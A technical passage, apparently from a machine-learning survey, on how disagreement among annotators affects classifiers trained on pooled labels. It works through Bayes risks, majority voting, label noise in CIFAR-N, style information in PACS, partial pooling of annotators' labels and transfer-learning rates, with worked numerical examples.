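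Averaged over texts, the left side is at least ε, so the pooled and informed classifiers disagree at least ε/2 of the time. By Theorem 1, each disagreement adds at least γ to the pooled classifier's expected error, so the overall increase is at least γε/2.

In the example, γ can be as high as 0.6, the smaller of the two margins. Two random annotators come from different groups with probability ε = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The guaranteed gap is therefore 0.6 × 0.48/2 = 0.144, well below the true gap of 0.24. The factor of two causes the shortfall, because the classifiers disagree 40% of the time and ε/2 is only 24%.

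The condition on the margin is hard to satisfy. If one group is split evenly on a single text, γ is zero and the guarantee disappears. Theorem 1 handles this case better, because a tie on one text does not affect what the theorem implies for the others.

ε is also different from the rate at which annotators' labels disagree in a dataset. Two random labels for the example text differ with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.47. If every annotator had the same posterior of 0.62, this rate would still be 0.47, but ε would be zero and M would be useless.

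### Probabilities can suffer when decisions do not

Log-loss shows a cost even where the error rates are equal. The lowest average log-loss that a pooled model can reach is the entropy of the label given the text, H(Y|X), which measures how uncertain the label remains. For a two-way label with probability p,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An informed model can reach H(Y|X, M). The difference is the conditional mutual information between the label and M:

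$$H(Y \mid X)-H(Y \mid X,M) = I(Y;M \mid X)$$

*On Experiments* (2025) derives the same identity for any observation that helps to predict an unknown quantity. In the original example,

$$I(Y;M \mid X) = H(0.62)-0.6\,H(0.9)-0.4\,H(0.2)$$

$$= 0.958-0.281-0.289 = 0.388 \text{ bits}$$

Both groups contribute to this extra log-loss. Replacing 0.9 with 0.62 adds an average of 0.29 bits per label for group A, and replacing 0.2 with 0.62 adds 0.53 bits for group B. The extra log-loss from using one distribution in place of another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Group A's log-loss rises even though the pooled model predicts the group's most likely label, because the model gives that label a much lower probability than group A does.

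When group B's probability is 0.6, the loss is H(0.78) − 0.6 H(0.9) − 0.4 H(0.6), or about 0.090 bits, less than a quarter of the earlier loss. The gap in error is zero here, but the loss is not, because the mutual information is zero only if every value of M has the same posterior on essentially every text. The mutual information therefore detects posterior drift in the broad sense, while the gap in error detects only drift that changes the most likely label.

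Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a reason to prefer log-loss to the many other ways of scoring probabilities. They measure the value of extra information by how much it lowers the best achievable loss. They require that this value not increase when the quantity of interest is replaced with a summary that keeps everything relevant to the extra information. With three or more possible labels, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a choice of units. Other measures also meet it when there are only two labels, as in the example.

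Whether the lost bits matter depends on how people use the probabilities. If a moderator removes every text whose probability of being offensive is at least 0.5, pooling doesn't change the decision in the second version of the example. If the cutoff is 0.7, the moderator removes the text for everyone because the pooled probability is 0.78, although group B's own probability is 0.6, which is below the cutoff.

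### Majority voting

Many datasets contain one label per item, the majority vote of several annotators. A model trained on these labels learns the probability of winning the vote. Suppose that each text gets five labels from randomly drawn annotators and that each label is "offensive" with probability 0.62. The chance of at least three "offensive" labels is

$$10(0.62)^3(0.38)^2+5(0.62)^4(0.38)+(0.62)^5 \approx 0.717$$

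The best model trained on majority labels therefore outputs about 0.72 with five labels per text and about 0.89 with 25. It predicts "offensive" either way, so its error on individual labels is still 38%, but its confidence grows with the number of labels. With five labels per text, the added confidence increases the log-loss on individual labels by about 0.03 bits.

The make-up of the panel matters as well. If every panel has exactly three annotators from A and two from B, the chance that "offensive" wins is about 0.82, even though A's share is still 60%. The three A annotators usually agree, and they form a majority on their own.

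Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyse this inflation in *How many labelers do you have?*, using a model with two labels. All annotators share one scoring rule, a weighted sum of the input's features. The sign of the score determines the correct label, and the further the score is from zero, the more likely each annotator is to give that label. Training on all the labels recovers the right weights, while training on majority votes gives weights that point in the right direction but are too large by a factor that grows with √m, where m is the number of voters per item. In the example, the log-odds rise from 0.93 with five voters to 2.10 with 25, a factor of 2.26, which is close to √5 ≈ 2.24.

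Voting also wastes labels. In Cheng and colleagues' model, collecting a hundred times as many labels per item cuts the variance of the estimated direction a hundredfold if training uses all the labels, but only about tenfold if it uses the votes. With many voters, the outcome is nearly certain except for items close to the boundary, so only about 1/√m of the items, where m is the number of labels per item, still help to locate the boundary.

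Cheng and colleagues also found that voting can be better when annotators differ in reliability and the trained model assumes the wrong relation between score and probability. As m grows, training on all labels stops becoming more precise, but training on votes continues to improve because the vote discards the probabilities that the model gets wrong. However, their annotators all share one scoring rule and therefore one most likely label for each item. This supports voting as a remedy for slips and uneven reliability, but it doesn't cover groups A and B, who have different most likely labels.

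On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that training on majority votes instead of vote shares lowered accuracy only slightly, from 86.9% to 85.7%, but made the predicted probabilities much worse. Log-loss against the annotators' votes was 43% higher, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.0 percentage points instead of 1.9. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports a similar pattern on three image and text datasets. Training on the annotators' label distribution matched or exceeded the accuracy of single-label training and reduced the KL divergence from that distribution by 32% on average.

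These comparisons show that vote shares are a better target than votes, but not that either represents individual annotators well. A model trained on vote shares still gives everyone the same answer. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority vote in eight tasks from three datasets. In many tasks, a significant proportion of annotators had agreement scores of 0.4 or less with the majority. Careless annotators would also score low, but the scores also varied between demographic groups, which is harder to explain by carelessness.

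*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares a model of each demographic group's safety labels with a model of the majority vote. For most groups, the group's model identified items that the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. A model trained only on the majority votes cannot learn these disagreements. A dataset with all the labels but no annotator information still shows how many annotators disagreed with the majority, but not which groups they belonged to.

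### Training with annotators' identities and predicting without them

Several well-known methods use the source of each label during training but receive only the input when they predict. Zhu and colleagues tested three of them: CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO. According to the benchmark paper *WILDS* (2020), CORAL was designed for adapting to unlabelled data from a new source, IRM for generalising to unseen sources and GroupDRO for handling changes in the mix of subgroups.

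CORAL makes the inputs from different sources look alike to the model. A neural network turns each input into a list of d numbers, its features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add a penalty to the ordinary training loss for differences between the covariances of these features in two sources:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2$$

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the two sources, and ‖C_S − C_T‖_F² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The penalty does not use the labels, so if groups A and B label the same texts, the matrices are identical, the penalty is zero, and CORAL reduces to pooled training.

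IRM, short for invariant risk minimisation, does look at labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, motivate it with a model that learns to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly on green pastures, and then fails on cows at the beach. The link between grass and cows varies from one set of photographs to another, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" is stable. IRM looks for features Φ(X) on which a single classifier is optimal for every source. For common losses, this requires

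$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ \text{source } e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ \text{source } e']$$

for every feature value h that occurs in both sources. In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the training loss for departures from this condition.

No features of the example text can satisfy the condition, since group A's average is 0.9 and group B's is 0.2. Suppose the data also contain a second, equally common text for which the two figures are swapped. Each group then calls 55% of the texts "offensive". Features can now satisfy the condition, but only by treating the two texts as identical. The resulting classifier calls both texts "offensive" and has an average error of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the best pooled classifier, which tells the texts apart, and 0.15 for the informed one. IRM discards features whose meaning varies between sources. This helps if the variation is an accident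 of how people collected the photographs, but with annotators the variation is part of what the model should predict.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested it on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with misleading backgrounds. With strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, GroupDRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training reached 21.3% with the same regularisation and 60.0% with the standard amount. The bird in each photograph determines the correct label, so a good enough classifier could be right for all the groups at once.

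No single answer to the example text can suit both annotator groups. With log-loss, GroupDRO predicts a probability of 0.5, which gives each group a loss of 1 bit, because a higher probability would raise B's loss and a lower one would raise A's. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a GroupDRO solution is also a solution (or at least a stationary point) of ordinary training with different weights on the groups. Here those weights are 3/7 for A and 4/7 for B, which are also the group shares at which the pooled answer flips.

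If the classifier picks its label at random with this probability, each group has an error of 0.5. The worst group's error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the average rises from 0.38 to 0.5. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group might reasonably accept that trade, but GroupDRO can't give both groups the answers they would choose.

The limit on average error is the same for every method of this kind. However a method chooses its classifier f, if f sees only the text, its error on text x is

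$$1-P(Y=f(x) \mid x) \geq 1-\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

Averaged over texts, the error is at least R_pool. The proof doesn't depend on the training procedure, so neither a better penalty nor a larger network can bring the error below R_pool on the same mix of annotators. With limited data, such a method may still beat ordinary pooled training by learning more efficiently. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on sentiment labels, none of the three methods beat pooled training.

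This also helps explain why pooled training has such a good reputation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections, and found that carefully tuned pooled training matched the best published results. In six of the collections, the source changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct, so one classifier can suit every source. In an earlier version of their paper, *Domain Generalization*, Zhu and colleagues argue that the finding comes mainly from data with covariate shift and doesn't carry over to posterior drift.

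### When annotator information fails to help

Both theorems compare ideal classifiers, which know the relevant probabilities exactly. A real informed model has to estimate them from fewer labels for each value of M. In the version of the example where both groups lean towards "offensive" and B's probability is 0.6, a model that learns B's answer from only three of B's labels will pick "not offensive" 35% of the time. Its expected error on group B is 0.47, versus 0.40 for the pooled answer. Sharing what it learns across texts and annotators reduces this problem, but a model with annotator information can still do worse than one without it.

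The informed model also needs M at prediction time. A company that trains on annotators' profiles but knows nothing about its users has to average over M, so its best possible error is again R_pool. The same is true if the company needs one verdict for everybody. For example, a website that either removes a post for all readers or leaves it up can learn from an informed model that groups A and B differ, but it can't act on both groups' answers.

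Finally, M has to predict the differences well enough to change the answer. Suppose the model is given only whether an annotator is under 40, as 70% of group A and 50% of group B are. The probability of "offensive" is then 0.67 for younger annotators and 0.53 for older ones. The best answer for both is still "offensive", so the error stays at 0.38. Log-loss falls by about 0.015 bits, whereas knowing the group would lower it by 0.388. A large enough sample would show a difference between the age groups, but using age doesn't correct any of the model's answers. Demographic profiles may often be this weak, since they explained so little of the variation in safety ratings. An annotator's identifier or past labels can be much more informative, but an identifier is useless for someone who contributed no labels to the training data.

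## Image labels: two cases where pooling does little harm

Pooled training loses no accuracy if each input's most likely label is the same in every source. Two image datasets nearly meet this condition. In CIFAR-N, crowd workers mislabelled many photographs, but the correct class usually remained the most common answer. In PACS, the sources are four visual styles, and a horse is labelled as a horse whether it appears in a photograph or a pencil sketch.

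### Photographs relabelled by crowd workers

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. To make CIFAR-10N, researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training photographs, with three workers per photograph. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* that, if the original labels are treated as correct, a single worker's label is wrong for 17.2% of the photographs. Taking the majority of the three labels reduces this to 9.0%. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes and one label per photograph, also has 40.2% wrong labels.

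No real annotator labels like the "worst" set, because choosing its labels requires knowing the true class. The set also exaggerates how often workers confuse classes. Suppose each worker recognises a certain photograph with probability 0.7 and otherwise always names the same wrong class. The "worst" label is correct only if all three workers are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.34. The most likely "worst" label is therefore the wrong class, even though most workers know the right one.

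### Relative signal strength

Label noise can be seen as posterior drift between noisy labels and true ones, because the photographs are the same and only the label probabilities differ. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, build a theory on this view. They measure how clearly the noisy labels point to the true answer for an input x, and call this the relative signal strength:

$$\mathcal{M}(x)=\min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x)-\tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x)-\eta_j(x)}$$

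Here $\eta_j(x)$ is the true probability of label j and $\tilde\eta_j(x)$ is its probability among the noisy labels. The numerator is how far label j falls behind the leading label in the noisy data, and the denominator is how far it falls behind in truth. A fraction of 0/0 counts as infinite. Their example has three classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
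| Noisy probability | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Distance behind the leader, true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance behind the leader, noisy | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | 0.3 | ∞ | 0.5 |

The relative signal strength is the smallest ratio, 0.3. A classifier that wrongly picks class 1 here loses 1 in true accuracy but only 0.3 in accuracy on the noisy labels, so the mistake is harder to detect in the training data.

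The relative signal strength is zero if the noisy labels favour a different class from the true ones. Otherwise, with only two classes, it is the noisy margin divided by the true margin.

Relative signal strength and KL divergence can rank the usefulness of labels differently. Suppose three classes have true probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. One set of noisy labels gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and another gives 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The KL divergence from the truth is about twelve times larger for the first set, because it swaps the probabilities of the two less likely classes. Yet the first set has slightly higher relative signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67, because its most likely class leads the second most likely by a wider margin.

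### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Noise-ignorant training minimises the error on the noisy labels as if they were all correct. This is ordinary pooled training, except that the goal is to predict the true labels. How far can the resulting classifier fall short of the best possible one?

Suppose that the relative signal strength exceeds κ on all but a share ε of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues bound the excess error, meaning the error on true labels beyond the Bayes risk, in three steps:

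1. Where the signal exceeds κ, the excess error on true labels is at most 1/κ times the excess error on noisy labels.
2. On the remaining inputs the excess error can't be more than 1, so they add at most ε to the average.
3. With n training labels, noise-ignorant training reduces the expected excess error on noisy labels to roughly √(V/n), where V measures how flexible the class of models is.

Together these give, up to constants and logarithms,

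$$\text{expected excess error} \;\lesssim\; \epsilon+\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

The result assumes that the class of models contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. Learning takes more labels when the signal is weak. With κ = 0.3, the same guarantee on the second term takes about eleven times as many labels as with κ = 1, because 1/0.3² ≈ 11.

No method that sees only noisy labels can promise much better. For any such method, there is a problem with the same ε and κ on which its expected excess error is at least

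$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon+\frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}$$

where K is the number of classes and c is a constant. To see where the first term comes from, imagine that a share ε of the data consists of copies of one photograph whose noisy label is always "cat", whatever its true class. The labels give no clue to the true class, so in the worst case a guess is wrong with probability at least (K − 1)/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.04, the parts of the two bounds that more data cannot remove are 3.6 and 4 percentage points.

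This guarantee concerns the worst case. On a particular dataset, a method can still beat noise-ignorant training if it has some true labels or makes a correct assumption about the errors. Models that estimate each annotator's error rates try to do the latter.

### Noise immunity

The term ε can be zero even when most labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if, for every input, the most likely noisy label is also the most likely true label. When the true class of each input is certain, the problem is immune as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong label.

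Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes, as a worker who clicks at random does. With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, the correct class has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has about 8.9%. The correct class remains the most common label as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. With K classes, the limit is (K − 1)/K.

Immunity is easier to lose when the true class is uncertain. If the two most likely classes are almost tied, errors that even slightly favour one of them can change which label is most likely. Zhu and colleagues prove that only symmetric noise below the limit guarantees immunity for every possible true posterior.

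They tested the limit by replacing CIFAR-10 labels with random wrong ones and training a linear classifier on image features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images.

| Wrong labels | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 76.9% | 10.1% | 0.9% |

Accuracy starts to fall before 90% because the correct class's lead becomes too small to detect reliably with 50,000 labels. Beyond 90%, the classifier does worse than chance because the correct label is the rarest.

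Labeling errors do more damage when they depend on the photograph. When Zhu and colleagues used synthetic noise of this kind, accuracy was 98.2% when 30% of the labels were wrong but only 74.7% when 50% were wrong. With symmetric noise at the same 50% rate, accuracy was 99.1%.

### The result on human labels

For the human labels, Zhu and colleagues again trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features without accounting for the noise, and they tuned its settings on noisy labels too. The table compares this classifier with ProMix, which tries to pick out correctly labelled photographs during training and led the benchmark's public ranking at the time.

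| Training labels | Wrong | Linear classifier | ProMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0% | 99.25% | |
| CIFAR-10N, majority | 9.0% | 98.69% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 17.2% | 98.80% | 97.39% |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40.2% | 95.71% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0% | 92.85% | |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 83.17% | 73.79% |

The linear classifier trails ProMix only on the "worst" labels. Replacing its log-loss with a sigmoid loss, which limits the influence of any single label, raised its accuracy on these labels to 96.66%. But the comparison favours the linear classifier, because DINOv2 had already learned from a far larger collection of images. With features from an older network trained on the labelled ImageNet collection, the same method reached 85.3% on the "worst" labels.

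Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the most likely label changes on at most about 4% of inputs in the "worst" set. They estimated this by training one linear classifier on the original labels and another on the "worst" labels, then treating their outputs as the true and noisy probabilities. This is weaker evidence than direct counts of many workers' answers. If the two classifiers have the accuracies in the table, they must disagree on between 3.5% and 5.0% of the test photographs, so the estimate adds little to the accuracy figures. A linear classifier may also miss unusual photographs that most workers misjudge.

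Human errors are still much more harmful than random ones. Symmetric noise on 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels reduced accuracy by 0.15 points, while the "worst" human labels reduced it by 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100N, human errors at almost the same rate reduced accuracy by 9.7 points. Li and colleagues found that 35% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N are for a closely related class, such as another kind of tree. Such errors can concentrate on one wrong class and outnumber the correct labels. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training photographs per class, which may explain part of the larger drop.

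### Why large networks do worse on the same labels

End-to-end training adjusts the whole network, including the layers that compute the features, so a large network can memorise the wrong labels of individual photographs. A linear classifier on fixed features has much less capacity to memorise them. It has to fit patterns shared by many similar photographs, so scattered errors mostly cancel out.

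Li and colleagues show the change during training. They took a medium-sized image network pretrained on ImageNet and trained all of it on the "worst" labels. After two passes through the data, its predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong. After 40 passes they differed from only 0.6%, because the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new photographs was 72.1%.

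Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training from the same starting points. On the "worst" labels, a linear classifier on a small version of DINOv2 reached 91.1% accuracy, but further training of the whole network reduced accuracy to 67.4%. With the original labels, further training raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. Adapting the features is therefore useful in itself, but the wrong labels made it harmful.

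This is consistent with the theory. The upper bound contains √(V/n), and a network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs has a V of at least 50,000. The bound then exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the error rate. Even with fixed features, a linear classifier can overfit when labels are scarce. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) uses only 5,000 training photographs for this reason.

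Researchers still use CIFAR-N to test methods that train the network itself. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), a small eight-layer network reached 61.8% accuracy on the "worst" labels with log-loss and 75.3% with a loss designed to resist wrong labels. Li and colleagues instead remove suspect labels and train again, which raised their network's accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%. These results are below the linear classifier's 95.71% in 2024, but they come from smaller networks. With DINOv2 features, a classifier has little room left to improve on CIFAR-10N, but CIFAR-100N is still fairly hard.

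### Objects in four styles

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object: dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. Each style is a domain, and the information M is a short description such as "a pencil sketch". Zhu and colleagues, in their later work on the three Bayes risks, use PACS as an example of little or no posterior drift.

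They say that a problem has a universal Bayes classifier if the best pooled classifier, the best informed classifier and the best classifier with full knowledge of the domain always give the same answer:

$$f_{\text{pool}}(x)=f_{\text{DI}}(x,m)=f_{\text{full}}(x,d)\quad\text{for all } x, m, d$$

By Theorem 1, knowing M then can't reduce the Bayes risk. The condition holds, for example, if no input can occur in more than one domain, because the input then determines the domain. The style of a pencil sketch is clear from the image, but which annotator will label a sentence isn't clear from the sentence.

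M can still help a model that is too simple to learn the best classifier. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers from two intervals:

| Domain | Inputs | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 0 and 2 | Positive above 1, negative below |
| 2 | Between 4 and 6 | Positive above 5, negative below |

A flexible classifier needs no domain information, because it can learn to switch from negative to positive at 1, back to negative between the intervals, and to positive again at 5. A linear classifier has only one threshold. If 60% of the inputs come from domain 1, its best threshold is 1, which labels every input from domain 2 positive. Half of those labels are wrong, so the overall error is 0.4/2 = 0.2. A linear classifier that also receives the domain can use a threshold of 1 for domain 1 and 5 for domain 2, and make no errors.

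The domain information helps here only by making up for the limits of the linear classifier. Zhu and colleagues prove that under the universal Bayes classifier condition, this advantage disappears as the model classes become flexible enough to approximate any classifier.

To test the idea on PACS, they trained linear classifiers on three styles and tested them on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. The image features came from fixed networks of different sizes. The informed classifier also received features of the style description. The table gives average accuracy without and with the description.

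| Image network | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% → 95.4% | 96.7% → 96.8% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% → 89.0% | 93.8% → 94.1% | 96.1% → 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% → 93.3% | 91.3% → 94.0% | 95.4% → 96.2% |

For CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and for DINOv2, the gain from style descriptions shrinks as the network gets larger, as Zhu and colleagues expected. The pattern is less regular for DINOv3. Its medium-sized version gains the most, 2.7 points, even though *DINOv3* (2025) reports large improvements over DINOv2 on several image tests. Nearly all of that gain comes from one test on photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%.

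The link to the theory is also loose. The theorem concerns increasingly flexible classifiers, whereas the classifiers here are all linear and only the networks that supply their features grow. Larger networks also leave fewer errors to correct. The description removed 11% of the errors for the small DINOv2 network, 6% for the medium one and 7% for the large one, a much weaker trend than the gains in points suggest. Still, the gains are small in most tests, as expected if the correct label doesn't depend on the style.

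### When disagreement matters for accuracy

Both cases support the rule that accuracy depends on how often the most likely label changes between sources, not on how many labels disagree. Symmetric noise can make 80% of labels wrong without changing the most likely label for any photograph. But if 51% of workers call a certain wolf a dog, the best classifier for their labels gets it wrong, even though almost half the workers were right.

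Predicted probabilities can still suffer. With 80% symmetric noise, the best noise-ignorant model gives even a certain class a probability of only 0.2.

It also matters whose labels count as the truth. A classifier that matched every original CIFAR-10 label would match only 60% of the "worst" labels. This mismatch doesn't count against the classifier when a worker has mistaken a cat for a dog, but in subjective tasks people dispute whether there is one true label.

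This choice matters in the earlier example, where groups A and B answer "offensive" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 and the pooled probability is 0.62. If group A's view is the truth, the pooled labels have a relative signal strength of (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3, and a model trained on enough of them will learn the right answer. If group B's view is the truth, the relative signal strength is zero, and collecting more labels in the same proportions will make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

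## How far one annotator's labels help to predict another's

Training a separate model for each annotator would remove the bias of pooling, because other annotators' labels could not affect the predictions. But most annotators contribute few labels; in D3CODE, each participant rated only 40 comments. A model trained on so few labels makes large errors by chance, and other people's labels can reduce those errors even if those people have somewhat different standards.

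### Combining a person's own labels with the average

Suppose annotators differ in how often they call a certain kind of text "offensive". Their rates average 0.6, with a variance between annotators of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). We want to estimate one annotator's rate, p.

With enough annotators, the pooled estimate is 0.6 for everyone. Its mean squared error is the average of (0.6 − p)², which is the variance between people, 0.04.

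The other option is to use the share of "offensive" among the annotator's own n labels. For someone with rate p, this share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The average of p(1 − p) over all annotators is

$$\mathbb{E}[p]-\mathbb{E}[p^2] = 0.6-(0.6^2+0.04) = 0.20$$

so the mean squared error is 0.20/n. With one label, this is five times the error of the pooled estimate. The two tie at n = 5.

A weighted combination does better than either. Give weight w to the annotator's own share and 1 − w to the average of 0.6. The chance error in the share is zero on average whatever p is, so it is uncorrelated with the annotator's distance from 0.6, and the two errors simply add up:

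$$\text{MSE}(w) = w^2\,\frac{0.20}{n}+(1-w)^2\,0.04$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error that it achieves:

$$w = \frac{0.04}{0.04+0.20/n} = \frac{n}{n+5}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{0.20}{n+5}$$

| Own labels | Error of own share | Weight on own share | Error of combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
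| 95 | 0.0021 | 0.95 | 0.0020 |

Partial pooling combines an annotator's own labels with the average across annotators. Here the average acts like five extra labels, three of them "offensive". An annotator who said "offensive" four times out of five gets an estimate of (4 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.7 instead of 0.8. As the annotator labels more items, the five extra labels matter less and the estimate approaches the annotator's own share of "offensive" labels.

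In general, let v be the variance between people and s the average variance of a single label around its annotator's rate. After n labels from an annotator, the best weight on that annotator's own share is n/(n + s/v). The pooled estimate and the annotator's own share do equally well at s/v labels. If people are more alike, with v = 0.01, then s = 0.23 and the two tie at 23 labels. If people are identical, v is zero and the best estimate ignores who gave which label. If every annotator always or never says "offensive", s is zero and one label is enough to predict the rest of that annotator's labels.

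In practice, v and s are unknown. The multilevel models used for the chatbot ratings estimate both from the data, and neural networks get a similar effect by sharing most of their parameters between annotators.

Partial pooling has the lowest error on average, but not for every annotator. For an annotator with five labels and a true rate of 0.1, its mean squared error is 0.067, compared with 0.018 for an estimate from their own labels alone, because pooling pulls the estimate towards a majority they don't belong to.

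A better estimate of the rate reduces classification errors only if it moves the estimates for some annotators across 0.5. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, with the same mean and variance as before, answering "offensive" for everyone gets 40% of labels wrong, and a classifier that knew every rate exactly would get 31% wrong. One label per annotator doesn't reduce the error, because a single "not offensive" lowers the estimate only to exactly 0.5. Five labels reduce the error to 36%, about halfway to the minimum. The three Bayes risks are therefore R_pool = 0.40, R_full = 0.31 and, if M consists of five past labels, R_DI = 0.36.

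### What another annotator's label is worth

The example covers only one kind of text. Real texts all differ, so a model has to predict an annotator's answer from labels on similar texts, many of which only other annotators have labelled. In transfer learning terms, the annotator to be predicted is the target and the others are sources.

Cai and Wei worked out how much source labels can help if source and target agree on the more likely label for every input. Let η_P(x) and η_Q(x) be the probabilities that the source and the target call text x "offensive". Besides agreement, Cai and Wei assume that

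$$\left|\eta_P(x)-\tfrac12\right| \;\geq\; C\left|\eta_Q(x)-\tfrac12\right|^{\gamma}$$

for some positive constant C. The number γ is the relative signal exponent. Take C = 1 and a text that the target calls "offensive" with probability 0.6. The source's probability must then be at least 0.6 if γ = 1, but only 0.51 if γ = 2. If γ = ½, it must be at least 0.82. A smaller exponent therefore means a more informative source. The relative signal strength used for the image labels is a ratio at one input, whereas γ describes how quickly the source's signal fades as the target becomes less decided.

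Their main result is a minimax rate, which is the best guarantee that any method can give for the hardest problem that meets the assumptions. With $n_P$ source labels and $n_Q$ target labels, the excess error on the target is, up to a constant factor,

$$(n_{\text{eff}}+n_Q)^{-r}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n_P^{(2\beta+d)/(2\gamma\beta+d)}, \qquad r = \frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}$$

Here d is the number of features that describe an input. β, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the target's probability changes from one input to similar ones. α is larger when fewer inputs have a target probability close to ½.

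Without source labels, only $n_Q$ remains in the brackets. The first term, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is therefore the number of target labels that the source labels can replace, which Cai and Wei call the effective sample size. For β = 1 and d = 2 it is:

| γ | 1,000 source labels replace | 1,000,000 source labels replace |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 10,000 target labels | 100,000,000 target labels |
| 1 | 1,000 target labels | 1,000,000 target labels |
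| 2 | 100 target labels | 10,000 target labels |

With γ = 1, one source label replaces one target label. With γ = 2, it takes ten source labels to replace one target label in the first column and a hundred in the second, so the number needed per target label grows as source labels accumulate. With γ = ½, a source label is worth more than a target label. This can happen if the source is an expert who labels borderline cases consistently while the target labels them almost at random. The goal is only to find the target's more likely label, and the expert's answers reveal it with fewer labels.

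These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. If a source's lead over 50% is always 0.3 times the target's, γ is 1 and each source label counts as one target label in the formula. But as with the noisy image labels, it takes about 11 source labels to give as clear a signal as one target label.

The formula is also a poor guide to how many labels a language model needs. With β = 1 and α = 0, halving the excess error takes 16 times as many labels when there are two features and about four million times as many when there are 20. Real models avoid this growth because they learn from regularities much stronger than the smoothness assumed here.

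### The weighted nearest-neighbour classifier

Cai and Wei show that a simple method attains the minimax rate. It looks up the labels of similar texts and takes a weighted vote. Suppose that γ = 2, β = 1 and d = 2, with 125,000 source labels and 7,500 target labels. The source labels are worth 125,000^(2/3) = 2,500 target labels, so the effective total is N = 10,000. To classify a new text, the method proceeds as follows:

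1. It takes the nearest $N^{-d/(2\beta+d)}$ = 1% of each set of labels, which is 1,250 from the source and 75 from the target.
2. It gives each target label a weight of $N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ = 0.1 and each source label a weight of $N^{-\gamma\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ = 0.01.
3. It answers "offensive" if the weighted share of "offensive" labels is above ½.

The weights match the signal strength on texts that are just clear enough to classify. On these texts, the target's probability is about 0.1 away from ½, and the source's may be only 0.1² = 0.01 away.

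The weights depend on β and γ, which nobody knows in practice, so Cai and Wei also give a version that adds neighbours one at a time until the evidence for one label passes a threshold. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. If the source's neighbours point to one label and the target's point to the other, the method chooses the label with the stronger statistical evidence. This is sensible if the two annotators really agree on that input, since one set of neighbours must then be misleading. If they really disagree, labels from a large source can outweigh those of the annotator whose answers the classifier should predict.

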